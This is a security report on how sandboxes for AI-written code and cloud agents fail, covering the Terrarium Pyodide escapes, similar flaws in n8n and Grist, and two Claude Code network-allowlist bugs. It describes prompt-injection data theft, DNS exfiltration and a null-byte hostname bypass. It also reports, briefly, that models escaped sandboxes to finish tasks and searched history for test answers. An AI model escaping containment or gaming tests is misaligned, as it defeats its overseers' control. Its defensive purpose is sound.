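# Implementation flaws in sandboxes for AI-generated code and cloud-hosted agents

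## What a sandbox for AI-written code promises and where it can fail

A sandbox is an environment that runs untrusted code while limiting what that code can read, change or contact. Web browsers have long used sandboxes for the code in web pages, and cloud companies use them to run many customers' programs on one machine. AI companies now use them to run programs written by a language model, often seconds earlier and without anyone having read them.

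During 2025 and 2026, security researchers reported a series of cases in which a sandbox of this kind had a reasonable design but failed because of a bug, a default setting or a connection that its builders had forgotten. These are implementation flaws, meaning faults in how people built or configured the sandbox rather than in the isolation method they chose. In this report, an escape is any case in which sandboxed code reaches something the sandbox was meant to keep from it, including the network. Some projects use the word more narrowly. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the disclosure policy of a sandbox described below, reserves it for problems that let arbitrary code run on the host machine. Tuttle (2026), writing for the cloud company Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, argues that one overlooked network path can amount to an escape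 even when the virtual machine around the code works as designed. The broader definition suits AI products better, because a customer whose files have leaked has little reason to care how they got out.

### Why AI products run code

Language models produce text one token at a time and are unreliable at long calculations. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study from the security company Trend Micro, explains that products make up for this by turning the user's question into a script. If a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks which region grew fastest, the model writes a few lines of Python, a service runs them on the file, and the model uses the result to write its answer. A service that runs model-written code and returns the result is called a code interpreter. Park examined ChatGPT's Data Analyst, which ran the Python on OpenAI's servers beside a small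 web server that carried files and results in and out.

A coding agent reads, edits and runs code in a user's project. Asked to fix a failing test, it opens the source files, changes them, installs the libraries the project needs and runs the test. If the test still fails, it reads the error and tries again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this on the user's computer, with access to files, the command line and the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a coding agent would be of limited use without such access.

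A code interpreter on a company's servers puts the company's systems and its other customers at risk. A developer's laptop has no other customers on it, but it holds login keys, cloud credentials and years of unrelated files. According to the University of Cambridge's guide to running coding agents in Docker's sandboxes, the agent gets the project's files, its own copy of the Docker software and a limited outbound connection, but no access to the rest of the disk, the computer's other processes, or any secret that the user has not deliberately passed in.

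### How hostile code gets inside

This matters mainly because the code inside the sandbox may not be what the user wanted. One reason is prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or message that a model treats as instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker types the prompt, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model later processes. An attacker could plant instructions for the code interpreter in a cell of the uploaded spreadsheet, or for the coding agent in a bug report or a comment in a source file.

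Models have become better at ignoring such text. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. This resistance does little when a trusting user passes the instructions to the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like a routine setup task. One of its steps told Claude Code to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only a limit in the environment would have prevented this, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping Claude from reading the credentials.

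Malicious code can also arrive in a package. Most software depends on libraries that strangers maintain, and installing a library can immediately run its author's code. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* lists, as one ordinary source of untrusted code, a chain of dependencies that an agent pulled in because it "looked right". If an attacker has taken over one library in the chain, installing it can run malicious code even when the user, the model and the prompt are all benign.

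Sometimes no attacker is involved. Anthropic says its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

A sandbox's builders cannot know in advance which of these they will face, so they plan for the worst. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, made this a principle of Firecracker, its open-source software for running small virtual machines. It treats customers' workloads as sacred, meaning it does not touch them, but also as malicious, meaning it defends against them. A threat model states who might attack, with what means, and what the defender must protect. For AI-written code, the sensible threat model assumes the attacker fully controls everything inside the sandbox from the start. *The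 Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates what the surrounding system allows from whether the model behaves well. Even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing limits its actions. If the underlying system blocks an action, an attacker who has captured the model gains nothing by attempting it.

### The isolation layers, from weakest to strongest

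Programs reach the disk, the network and each other by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's essay, counts roughly 340 system calls in Linux, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. An untrusted program may be able to escape through a fault in any part of that code it can reach. The isolation layers differ in how much of the code they leave within reach. Each also relies on certain "trusted" components and holds only as long as those components have no exploitable fault.

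Language-level sandboxes run the code in an interpreter from which the builder has removed the dangerous functions. The untrusted code shares a process with the host program, so isolation depends entirely on the interpreter, and one overlooked object may let the code escape. WebAssembly, a related approach, is stricter. It is a compiled format that runs in a small virtual machine with no system calls, and its programs can call only the outside functions that the host program provides. Its security depends on the runtime checking every memory access and on the safety of each function the builder chose to provide. Placing WebAssembly among the weaker sandboxes is debatable. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* rates it strong within a limited scope, and *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) presents it as a secure alternative to containers. The risk depends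 largely on what the host program can access, because a fault in the runtime, or a provided function that allows too much, puts the code directly inside that program.

Operating-system process sandboxes run the code as an ordinary process and have the kernel enforce rules on it, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the network. Seatbelt does this on macOS, while Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap do it on Linux. No second system has to start, which matters for short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool of this type, aims for a startup time under 10 milliseconds and argues that containers and virtual machines are too heavyweight for a Python call lasting 50 milliseconds. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor both use process sandboxes on users' computers. The security of these sandboxes depends on the entire host kernel and on the person who wrote the rules.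 gVisor's developers write in their introduction to security that code in this position is "only one system call away from host compromise".

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. Linux gives the group its own view of files, processes and network interfaces, and caps its use of memory and processor time. Docker, the best-known container software, also blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default, which leaves about 300. A container's isolation therefore depends on the kernel and on the program that sets the container up. In January 2024 a flaw in that program, runc, became public as CVE-2024-21626. runc had left a reference to a host folder open when it started a container, so code inside could reach the host's files even though the container's separate view of the file system was intact.

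User-space kernels, of which gVisor is the main example, put a second kernel between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. gVisor's central program, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that rules out the most common kind of memory error, and handles the sandboxed code's calls itself. The Sentry may use only about 70 of the host kernel's system calls. To escape, an attacker would need one fault in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code. gVisor makes system calls slower and lacks some Linux features. Its developers also say that it does not stop some attacks, including those that read secrets from the processor's timing behavior and those that exploit faults in the software that launches the container before gVisor starts.

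A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The system inside is the guest, and the machine that runs it is the host. A hypervisor in the host's kernel uses processor features to isolate the guest's memory, and a separate program, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the few devices the guest needs. A microVM's isolation depends on the processor, the hypervisor and the monitor. Firecracker keeps its monitor as small as possible and adds a companion program, the jailer, that confines the monitor in case an attacker compromises it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) calls this the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. According to *SideKernel* (2026), the commercial agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox both use Firecracker.

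The size of the monitor matters. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher at the security firm told OpenAI's model GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary, full-featured virtual machine. He counted three escapes, though the first attempt froze the host before it had finished. Against Firecracker, a smaller monitor, the model again froze the machine but did not escape, though he says it might have with more time.

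The ranking is a rough guide. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that the device code supporting a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call, so using virtualization hardware does not by itself determine which system is safer. *SideKernel* calls containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against them, because that comparison depends on the threat model.

### The parts around the isolation layer

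An agent with no outside connections cannot fetch a library or deliver its work. Builders therefore open channels, and each one bypasses the isolation layer, however strong that layer is.

Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. An egress filter usually has an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuses all others. Vercel's filter runs on the host, outside the microVM, and reads the server name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. It checks the name against the permitted domains and the IP address against the permitted address ranges. It needs both kinds of rule because a service can change its address and one address can serve many unrelated sites. A filter may fail open, meaning that it permits all traffic when a rule is missing, empty or unreadable.

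The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a numeric address. A program sends its query to a nearby server called a resolver. If the resolver does not have the answer, it passes the query along until it reaches a server that the name's owner controls. A lookup therefore sends a small message to the owner and can bring one back, which engineers tend to forget when they think of DNS as basic infrastructure.

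Shared folders let files pass between the sandbox and the host. Whatever the sandboxed code writes there stays after the sandbox is gone, and programs on the host may open it. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can also sit inside a permitted folder and point outside it. Anthropic therefore advises that the software guarding the folder resolve the link before checking the path it leads to.

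Cloud machines add two more parts, the IAM role and the metadata service. An IAM (identity and access management) role is a cloud identity with a set of permissions, which a program can take on. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a role has no password of its own. One policy lists who may take it on, another lists what it may do, and whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials. A program usually gets these from the metadata service, an address inside the cloud machine that provides the machine's settings and temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, an application that requests credentials there receives every permission that the administrator gave the role. Sandboxed code that can reach the address can make the same request. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* lists two addresses for the service, one IPv4 and one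 IPv6, so where both are active, a rule that blocks only one leaves the other open.

Some builders avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder, and a program on the host swaps in the real credential for approved destinations. Vercel does something similar at its firewall. Hostile code can still use the credential for the approved purpose, but it cannot copy the credential for use elsewhere.

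### Four kinds of failure

Reports of sandbox escapes often run together failures that call for different repairs.

A sandbox with a weak design cannot provide the protection it promises, even if its builders make no mistakes. Lists of forbidden commands are the clearest case, because there are many ways to write the same command. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a project that collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tested them against bypasses proposed by a language model. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Adding a missing command to a list blocks one bypass but does not fix the weakness of the method.

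A sandbox with a sound design can still have errors in its code, and the strongest layer has had one. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an April advisory, reports that in certain Firecracker versions a user with administrator rights in the guest could make the monitor write outside its allotted memory. That could crash the monitor and, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, might run code on the host. The bug was in an optional feature that is off by default, and AWS said that none of its own services were affected. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. Three months earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer, Firecracker's second line of defense, involving symbolic links and the overwriting of host files. The kernel bug behind a Vercel Sandbox finding, described later, is also a coding error.

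In Anthropic's experience, bugs are concentrated in the newer parts of a sandbox. In its products, the hypervisors, gVisor and the system-call filters held, but a filter that its own engineers had written failed. The Trail of Bits test suggests caution in generalizing from this, because the virtual machine that failed there was made of standard parts that had been in use for years.

In these advisories, a CVE is the public identifier of a software vulnerability, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10. Under the current versions of the scale, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and scores of 9.0 and above critical. The same bug can score differently under different versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the entry at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the Firecracker bug 8.7 under version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3. Some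 flaws have no CVE. One of the bugs that GPT 5.6-Cyber used had a published fix but no CVE, and the Linux distribution on the test machine did not include the fix.

A misconfiguration is an error in settings or permissions, and it can occur even when the program code is flawless. Developers who want to nest a sandbox inside a Docker container often switch on "privileged" mode to get a single right they need. As *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains, that setting also removes the system-call filter, the limits on administrator rights and the isolation of devices. Default settings can also expose careful teams. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documents a service that offers both gVisor and microVMs. Sandboxed code cannot reach the machine's metadata under gVisor, but under microVMs it can until an administrator adds a network rule. A team that switches from gVisor to microVMs for stronger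 isolation and changes nothing else therefore gives sandboxed code access it did not have before. Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of error. In the 39 papers that Rashidi surveyed, no enforcement mechanism dealt with mistakes by the person writing the policy.

The last kind of failure is documentation that overstates what the sandbox does. The main example among the later cases is an AWS sandbox whose documentation described it as offline, although code inside could still make DNS lookups. Every component may work as its engineers intended, and the vendor can fix the problem by changing either the product or the documentation. Until then, customers who trusted the documentation are exposed and have no reason to add their own protection.

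### One promise taken apart

The claim "This sandbox has no outside network access" is true against hostile code only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. The code cannot open a connection to any internet address, in IPv4 or IPv6, by any protocol.
2. No name lookup leaves the sandbox. Either there is no resolver, or it answers from a fixed local list and passes nothing on.
3. The cloud machine's internal addresses are out of reach. On AWS the resolver, the metadata service and the time service all use addresses that work without an internet route, so removing the route does not remove them.
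4. An empty or unreadable allowlist blocks everything.
5. Every component reads a destination the same way. If the policy checker and the proxy that makes the connection interpret one hostname differently, the checker approves one destination and the proxy contacts another.
6. No permitted exception can pass data on. Many "offline" sandboxes still allow a package service or a storage bucket, and Tuttle warns that a trusted package service can become a relay.
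7. No connected program outside acts on what the code leaves behind, for instance by running a file from a shared folder.
8. The isolation layer holds. Code that reaches the host has the host's network.

The promise holds only if all eight conditions hold, so confidence in the promise is lower than confidence in any one condition. If a team were 95% sure of each condition, and the conditions were independent, it could be only about 66% sure of the promise (0.95⁸). These figures are invented and real conditions are not independent, but confidence in the promise would still be lower.

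In the sales spreadsheet example, data can still leak if seven conditions hold but the second does not. The code interpreter runs in a fully updated microVM with no internet route, no reachable metadata and no exceptions. A hidden instruction in the file leads the model to write code that reads the customer list and looks up domain names containing pieces of it, under a domain the attacker owns. The DNS resolver forwards these queries, and the attacker's server receives the list. The code never escapes the virtual machine. A failed attempt to load a web page from inside it would have confirmed the first condition but not shown that the second was unmet.

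That working resolver could result from any of the four kinds of failure. If the architects decided that DNS lookups were harmless, the design was weak. If the product had code to block lookups but the code did not work, it was a bug. If an administrator left a blocking option switched off, it was a misconfiguration. If the engineers kept DNS on purpose while the product page said "no network access", the documentation was wrong.

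## Cohere Terrarium and Python code that could reach its JavaScript host

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, published Terrarium in April 2024 as an open-source code interpreter for Python. Cohere's *Terrarium* (2024), the project's README, reports that the interpreter took 900 milliseconds to produce a simple bar chart and cost the company less than $30 a month to host during internal annotation work.

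### What each layer was meant to stop

Terrarium runs Python code in Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Pyodide needs a JavaScript program to host it, which is the web page in a browser and Node.js in Terrarium. Node.js runs JavaScript on servers and can open files, use the network and start other programs. It runs inside a Docker container, which Cohere hosted on Google's Cloud Run service.

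Cohere relied on Pyodide for most of the protection. According to the README, Python code inside it could not reach the real file system, the network or the host's memory, or start another program. It also could not see earlier users' work, because Terrarium replaced the Pyodide environment after every call. The container limited running time and separated Node.js from the rest of Cohere's network "in case of a breakout" from Pyodide. Cohere also wrote that it did not guarantee the sandbox's integrity, but that warning is easy to miss beside a list of things the code has "NO" access to.

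### How a harmless object led back to Node.js

Pyodide lets Python code hold a JavaScript object and use it much like a Python one. Its `jsglobals` setting determines which JavaScript objects Python can obtain this way. Terrarium's builders restricted it to a few objects of their own, including a mock `document`, which in a browser represents the web page. Node.js has no page, so the mock was presumably there for graphics libraries that expect a `document` object.

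*Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, traces CVE-2026-5752 to how Terrarium's developers created this mock object. They used an object literal, the JavaScript notation in which a programmer lists an object's properties between braces. An object made this way also has properties that the programmer didn't list.

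The extra properties come from JavaScript's inheritance. Each object has a link to another object, called its prototype. When a program reads a property that an object lacks, JavaScript looks for it on the prototype, then on the prototype's own prototype, and so on until the chain ends. An object literal links by default to a shared prototype, `Object.prototype`, which holds a reference to the function that constructs objects. That function's own prototype chain leads to the constructor for functions, which can turn text into working JavaScript.

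Sandboxed code could follow these links from the mock `document` to the function constructor. It could then create a function that returned the Node.js process's global object, and use that object to reach the parts of Node.js that open files and run system commands. This could work even if every property the builders had written into the mock was harmless, because the mock inherited the dangerous properties.

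WebAssembly's memory isolation held throughout the attack. The compiled Python interpreter can read and write only its own block of memory, and the attack didn't require access to memory outside it. The Python code requested a property through the bridge, and JavaScript running outside WebAssembly looked it up with all the rights of the Node.js process. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) explains that restricting a program's memory does not restrict the calls that the surrounding JavaScript makes available to it.

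### Root in the container

Reports differ on how far an attacker can get. CERT/CC says the attacker can run commands "as root within the container", root being the administrator account on a Linux system, and this matches the layout in the README. The headline of CipherWatch's *Cohere Terrarium AI Sandbox Escape* (2026) instead places the root code execution "on Host". The confusion probably comes from the official description, which refers to root privileges on "a host process". CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's incident response center, reproduces that description. The process is Node.js, which hosts Pyodide but itself runs inside the container. Reaching the machine underneath would take a second fault, and CERT/CC lists that only as a possibility.

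According to CERT/CC, an attacker with root in the container could still read environment variables, where many teams keep passwords and API keys, and reach databases and internal services on the same network. Terrarium replaces Pyodide after each call, but the README does not describe replacing the Node.js process, so an attacker who had taken over Node.js could probably also read files that later users sent.

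CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw 9.3 and classified the attack as local, meaning the attacker needs a way to run code on the system. A code interpreter provides that by design, and an attacker can use prompt injection to get hostile code into it. CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw on April 14, 2026.

### A late patch and a second route

Security researcher Jeremy Brown found the flaw with the help of AI tools. CERT/CC notified Cohere on February 19, 2026 and published its note on April 21, initially without a fix. Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution* reported that CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate a patch, and The Hacker News (2026) said a patch was unlikely because nobody was actively maintaining the project. An April 2025 copy of the repository's details dates the last code change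 to June 2024.

Those reports soon went out of date. By April 24 Cohere had released version 1.0.1, and CERT/CC revised its note to identify that version as the patch. Version 1.0.1 was the last release, and Cohere archived the repository and told users to upgrade or switch to an alternative.

Version 1.0.1 left open a second way out of Terrarium, which Tokarev and Pearl of the security company Cyera presented at the DEF CON security conference in August. It uses `ctypes`, a module in Python's standard library that lets Python code call compiled C functions directly, instead of the mock `document`. Pyodide's developers build it with Emscripten, a compiler that turns C into WebAssembly and adds JavaScript code to connect the result to its surroundings. Some of the functions Emscripten supplies run text as JavaScript in the host, and Python code in Terrarium could find and call them through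 `ctypes`.

Tokarev and Pearl say they had reported both routes to Cohere. The second became CVE-2026-61522, which also scored 9.3 and affects every version up to and including 1.0.1. The repository is archived, so no official fix will follow. Anyone still running Terrarium has to repair it themselves, confine it from outside or replace it.

That is harder for people who do not know they have Terrarium. The Hacker News counted 56 forks of it on GitHub in April. A fork is a copy that someone else controls, and it gets a fix only if its owner adds it. Other products may run the published container image without forking the code. Cohere's own Toolkit, a popular set of components for building AI applications, used Terrarium as its default Python interpreter, according to Cohere's release notes, *2024-05-17 (v1.0.3)* (2024). A team that built on the Toolkit at that time could have included Terrarium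 without choosing it.

Automated scanners may not help these teams. The vulnerability record that CIRCL reproduces lists only version 1.0.1 as affected by CVE-2026-5752, although CERT/CC identifies that version as the fix. A scanner that relied on this record would flag the patched release and miss the older, vulnerable ones.

### The same fault in n8n, Grist and other products

Tokarev and Pearl tested seven products that used Pyodide and escaped the sandbox in all seven through `ctypes` and Emscripten's functions. The developers had mostly blocked specific Python modules and functions, without accounting for other ways to do the same things.

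n8n is a platform on which users connect services such as email and databases into automated workflows, and may add steps written in Python. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-68668, gives the flaw a score of 9.9. Any logged-in user with permission to create or change workflows could run commands on the system hosting n8n, with the same rights as n8n itself. Those rights could include access to the stored credentials for every connected service. n8n's developers had already blocked one path through JavaScript's constructors, similar to the one that later defeated Terrarium. But as Cyera's *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)* shows, they had left `ctypes` available, along with an internal Pyodide function for evaluating code.

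Grist is a spreadsheet whose formulas are written in Python, so a document from a stranger can contain a program. It offers several sandboxes. On servers whose operators had chosen Pyodide, opening a malicious document could start arbitrary programs. MITRE's *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-24002, scores the flaw 9.1 and states that Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". Grist Labs had already put the word "sandbox" in quotation marks in a README for the feature, explaining that Pyodide was written for browsers and that the browser does the sandboxing.

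Grist's remark explains why so many teams made the same mistake. The browser already confines a web page that runs Pyodide, so Python code that reaches the page's JavaScript gains little access to the user's computer. Moving Pyodide to a server replaces the browser with Node.js. Relying on Pyodide alone on a server is closer to a weak design than to a coding error. Terrarium is a milder case because Cohere ran Node.js inside a container.

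A third advisory, CVE-2026-10613 with a score of 8.3, covers smolagents, Hugging Face's framework for building AI agents. The flaw was in an optional way of running code, which Hugging Face later removed. Three more of the seven received no CVE. LangChain's sandbox package is no longer maintained, and LangChain advises against using it in production. The maintainers of stlite, which packages Python apps for browsers and desktops, and cibuildwheel, which builds and tests Python packages, made no code changes because they considered isolation the responsibility of whoever deploys their software. That position is defensible for a developer's tool if it is plainly documented, but less so for a product sold as a safe place to run strangers' code.

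### Which repairs last

The narrowest fix is to give Python a JavaScript object with no prototype, so that it has no prototype chain to follow. Every function or object reachable from that object needs similar treatment, because each may have its own prototype chain. This can close CVE-2026-5752, but it has no effect on `ctypes`.

Removing `ctypes` blocks the known form of the second route. Tokarev and Pearl warn that Python code can often recover a blocked module by searching through objects already in memory, and that the available paths change with each version of Python. Removing Emscripten's functions for running JavaScript from the compiled file is more thorough, since Python code then has no such functions to find or call. Developers would still need to check the objects on the bridge.

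Grist's fix limited what Python code could do if it reached JavaScript. Version 1.7.9 runs Pyodide under Deno, an alternative to Node.js that blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator allows it. Grist released this version three weeks after receiving the report, according to the timeline in Tokarev's *Cellbreak* (2026). The protection depends on which permissions Deno is given. Grist's version allowed access to environment variables, so secrets stored there could remain exposed, and one setting turns Deno off. smolagents already used Deno when Tokarev and Pearl tested it, but its default settings allowed Deno to start other programs, so escaped code could start them too. They report that one route in LangChain's package bypassed Deno's check on starting programs.

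n8n moved Python out of Pyodide and into a separate program called a task runner, which became its fix in version 2.0.0. Researchers soon escaped from that as well. MITRE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) records one such flaw, which the security company JFrog reported in January with a score of 8.5. Another advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6392 · Npm · N8N*, covers an escape that n8n fixed in version 2.4.8. Its severity depended on a setting. In the default internal mode, the code could get out of the runner's restrictions and threaten n8n itself. In external mode, the runner had its own container and the attacker was confined to that. The new language-level restrictions failed much as the old ones had, and the container made the difference.

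A separate boundary enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine is therefore the only one of these repairs that also protects against routes nobody has found yet. Python can still reach JavaScript, but an attacker gains much less by getting there. Grist's hosted service had used gVisor all along, and Grist's developers recommend it for organizations that run their own servers.

Terrarium came with a container, so its users can get much of this protection without changing the code. They can run Node.js as an ordinary user instead of root, keep credentials out of the container, block its access to internal services and discard it after each job. CERT/CC also recommends network separation and a web application firewall, which searches incoming requests for known attacks. The firewall will probably help least, because every legitimate request to Terrarium contains a program, and a filter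 for hostile programs has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands.

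## Two faults in Claude Code's network allowlist

Network limits matter even more for Claude Code than for Terrarium, because Claude Code's sandbox lets code read most of the files on the user's computer. Anthropic launched the sandbox in October 2025, and within six months it had fixed two faults that each let sandboxed code connect to any server on the internet.

### A proxy as the only way out

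When a user turns on the sandbox, Claude Code runs its shell commands, and every program they start, under operating system restrictions (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). Anthropic's launch announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, explains that sandboxed code can reach the internet only through a local channel to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Like Vercel's firewall, which sits outside its microVM, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, though on the same computer. This should prevent hostile code from tampering with it.

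Suppose Claude installs a library from npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. The install command sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy compares that hostname with the user's allowlist, which can hold exact names such as `github.com` and wildcard rules such as `*.npmjs.org`, which match any name that ends in the part after the asterisk. If a rule matches, the proxy looks up the numeric address and connects. If no rule matches, Claude Code normally prompts the user, who can refuse, allow the connection once or add the domain to the list.

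Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 documentation that even an attacker who had manipulated Claude could not "contact any domains not explicitly allowed". In the launch announcement, it promised that a compromised Claude Code could not "phone home to an attacker's server", though it called the underlying software a research preview. Anthropic did document some limits. The proxy checks the destination of traffic but not its contents, so data could still leave through a broad permitted domain such as `github.com`. Data could also leave by domain fronting, in which a connection to a permitted site carries a request for a different site on the same hosting network. Neither of the two faults was among these limits.

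According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can by default read credential files for AWS and for SSH, a common way of logging in to other machines. It also inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. Users can block this access, but if they don't, hostile code can read a login key, and only the network limit keeps it from sending the key away. The limit applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules.

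### An empty list that permitted everything

Some users want Claude to have no network access, for example when it is working on confidential code that needs no new libraries. The documented way to do this was to leave the list of allowed domains empty, but until late November 2025 an empty list removed the network restriction.

| Setting for allowed domains | Intended result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
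| No setting | No restriction | No restriction |
| Empty list | No network access | No restriction |
| One domain | Access to that domain only | Access to that domain only |

The fault was in sandbox-runtime, the open-source library on which Anthropic builds the sandbox. The library started the filtering proxy only if the list contained at least one domain, which was reasonable because a proxy with an empty list has nothing to approve. But it used the same check to decide whether to restrict the network at all. An empty list therefore disabled both the proxy and the operating system's block on direct connections. Seatbelt and bubblewrap did not fail, because the library never configured them to block connections.

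The GitHub user bendrucker raised the problem on November 18, 2025. Three days later Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported it independently after reading the library's code. He had tested Claude Code with an empty allowlist and found that he could scan the internal network and send data to outside servers. Anthropic fixed the library on November 24 and Claude Code on November 26, in version 2.0.55.

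After the fix, any network setting, including an empty list, turns on the restriction, but the proxy starts only if there are domains to check. With an empty list, sandboxed code therefore cannot reach the network directly or through a proxy.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, describes a failure to enforce the network sandbox when a policy "did not configure any allowed domains". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists a low severity of 1.8 out of 10. Guan thinks this score understates the risk to people who relied on the documentation. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) supports him, since it describes a flaw in Docker's sandbox that opened only DNS lookups but scored 5.7.

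### Why filters that fail open go unnoticed

An empty allowlist can reasonably mean two things. Someone writing a security policy means that nothing is permitted, but a programmer who thinks of filtering as an optional feature may take it to mean that nobody has asked for filtering. A filter built on the second reading fails open, allowing all traffic when the list is empty, whereas one that fails closed blocks all traffic until a rule permits some of it.

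Other vendors differ in how they treat an empty allowlist. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, keeps its proxy in place for as long as the sandbox exists, so an empty policy blocks everything. In Blaxel's cloud sandbox, according to the documentation page *Proxy domains*, an empty list of allowed domains permits everything that a second list does not forbid. Customers who read that page know what to expect, but an engineer who moves an empty list from OpenShell to Blaxel goes from no access to almost unlimited access without changing the policy.

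Faults like this can last because nothing appears to be broken. If Claude Code had wrongly blocked a permitted domain, an installation would have failed and the developer would have investigated. With the empty list, every installation worked. A user could discover the problem only by trying a connection that should have been blocked, as Guan did when he compared versions 2.0.54 and 2.0.55. The fault affected the people who had chosen the strictest policy, and adding one harmless domain to their list would have turned their protection on.

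### One hostname with two readings

The second fault affected users whose allowlist included at least one wildcard rule. Guan gives the affected versions as 2.0.24 to 2.1.89. The proxy checked every name, but the name it approved could differ from the one the computer then looked up.

The difference came from how programming languages store text. JavaScript records the length of a piece of text, so the text can contain any character, including a null byte (a byte with the value zero). C, the language of most operating systems, conventionally treats a null byte as the end of the text and ignores whatever follows. *Three trust boundary CVEs in node.js*, an account of similar flaws by the security company Cantina, describes how this affects hostnames. A check written in JavaScript examines the whole name, but the system resolver, the part of the operating system that starts a DNS lookup, receives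 the same bytes and stops at the first null.

An ordinary hostname never contains a null byte, so the two readings normally agree, but hostile code can insert one. Claude Code's proxy accepted requests in SOCKS5, a protocol in which a program sends the proxy the name of the server it wants. SOCKS5 gives the name's length before the name itself, so a null byte in the middle does not cut the request short.

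Suppose an allowlist has a single rule, `*.example.org`. A program requests a 24-character hostname made of `example.com`, followed by a null byte and then `.example.org`.

| Component | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist filter | All 24 characters, ending in `.example.org` | Matches the wildcard rule and approves the request |
| System resolver | The first 11 characters, `example.com` | Looks up the address of `example.com` |
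| Proxy | The address from the resolver | Connects to `example.com`, which no rule permits |

Guan gives the same explanation in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, using a rule for Google's domains. The fault depends on wildcards because a wildcard rule checks only the end of a name. An exact rule for `example.org` checks the whole name, so the extra characters would prevent a match and the connection would be refused. A user whose list contained only exact names was therefore safe from this fault, and also from the empty-list fault.

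Programmers had known about this hazard for years. dmitshur (2020) observed in *net*, a report to the Go programming language's developers, that no valid hostname can contain a null byte and that Go's lookup function treated names containing one inconsistently. Node.js, the JavaScript system that also hosted Terrarium's Python interpreter, had the same weakness until June 2026. Node.js' *Thursday, June 18, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) lists the fix as CVE-2026-48930, rated medium. Until then, according to Cantina, Node.js checked only that a hostname was text before passing it to the resolver. Any Node.js program that approved names by their ending and then passed them on unchanged could have made the same mistake as Claude Code. Anthropic's fix came almost three months before the one in Node.js.

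### Checking the name once

Security engineers call this a parser differential, in which two components interpret the same input differently and an attacker exploits the difference. The general remedy is for the proxy to reject names with characters that a hostname cannot contain and convert the rest to a standard form, with lower-case letters and ordinary dots. The proxy then compares that form with the allowlist and passes exactly the same form to the resolver.

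In the example, the proxy would refuse the request at the first step because the name contains a null byte. A proxy that cut the name off at the null byte before checking it would also refuse the request, because the shortened name, `example.com`, matches no rule. Making the filter and the resolver use the same name is what protects the user.

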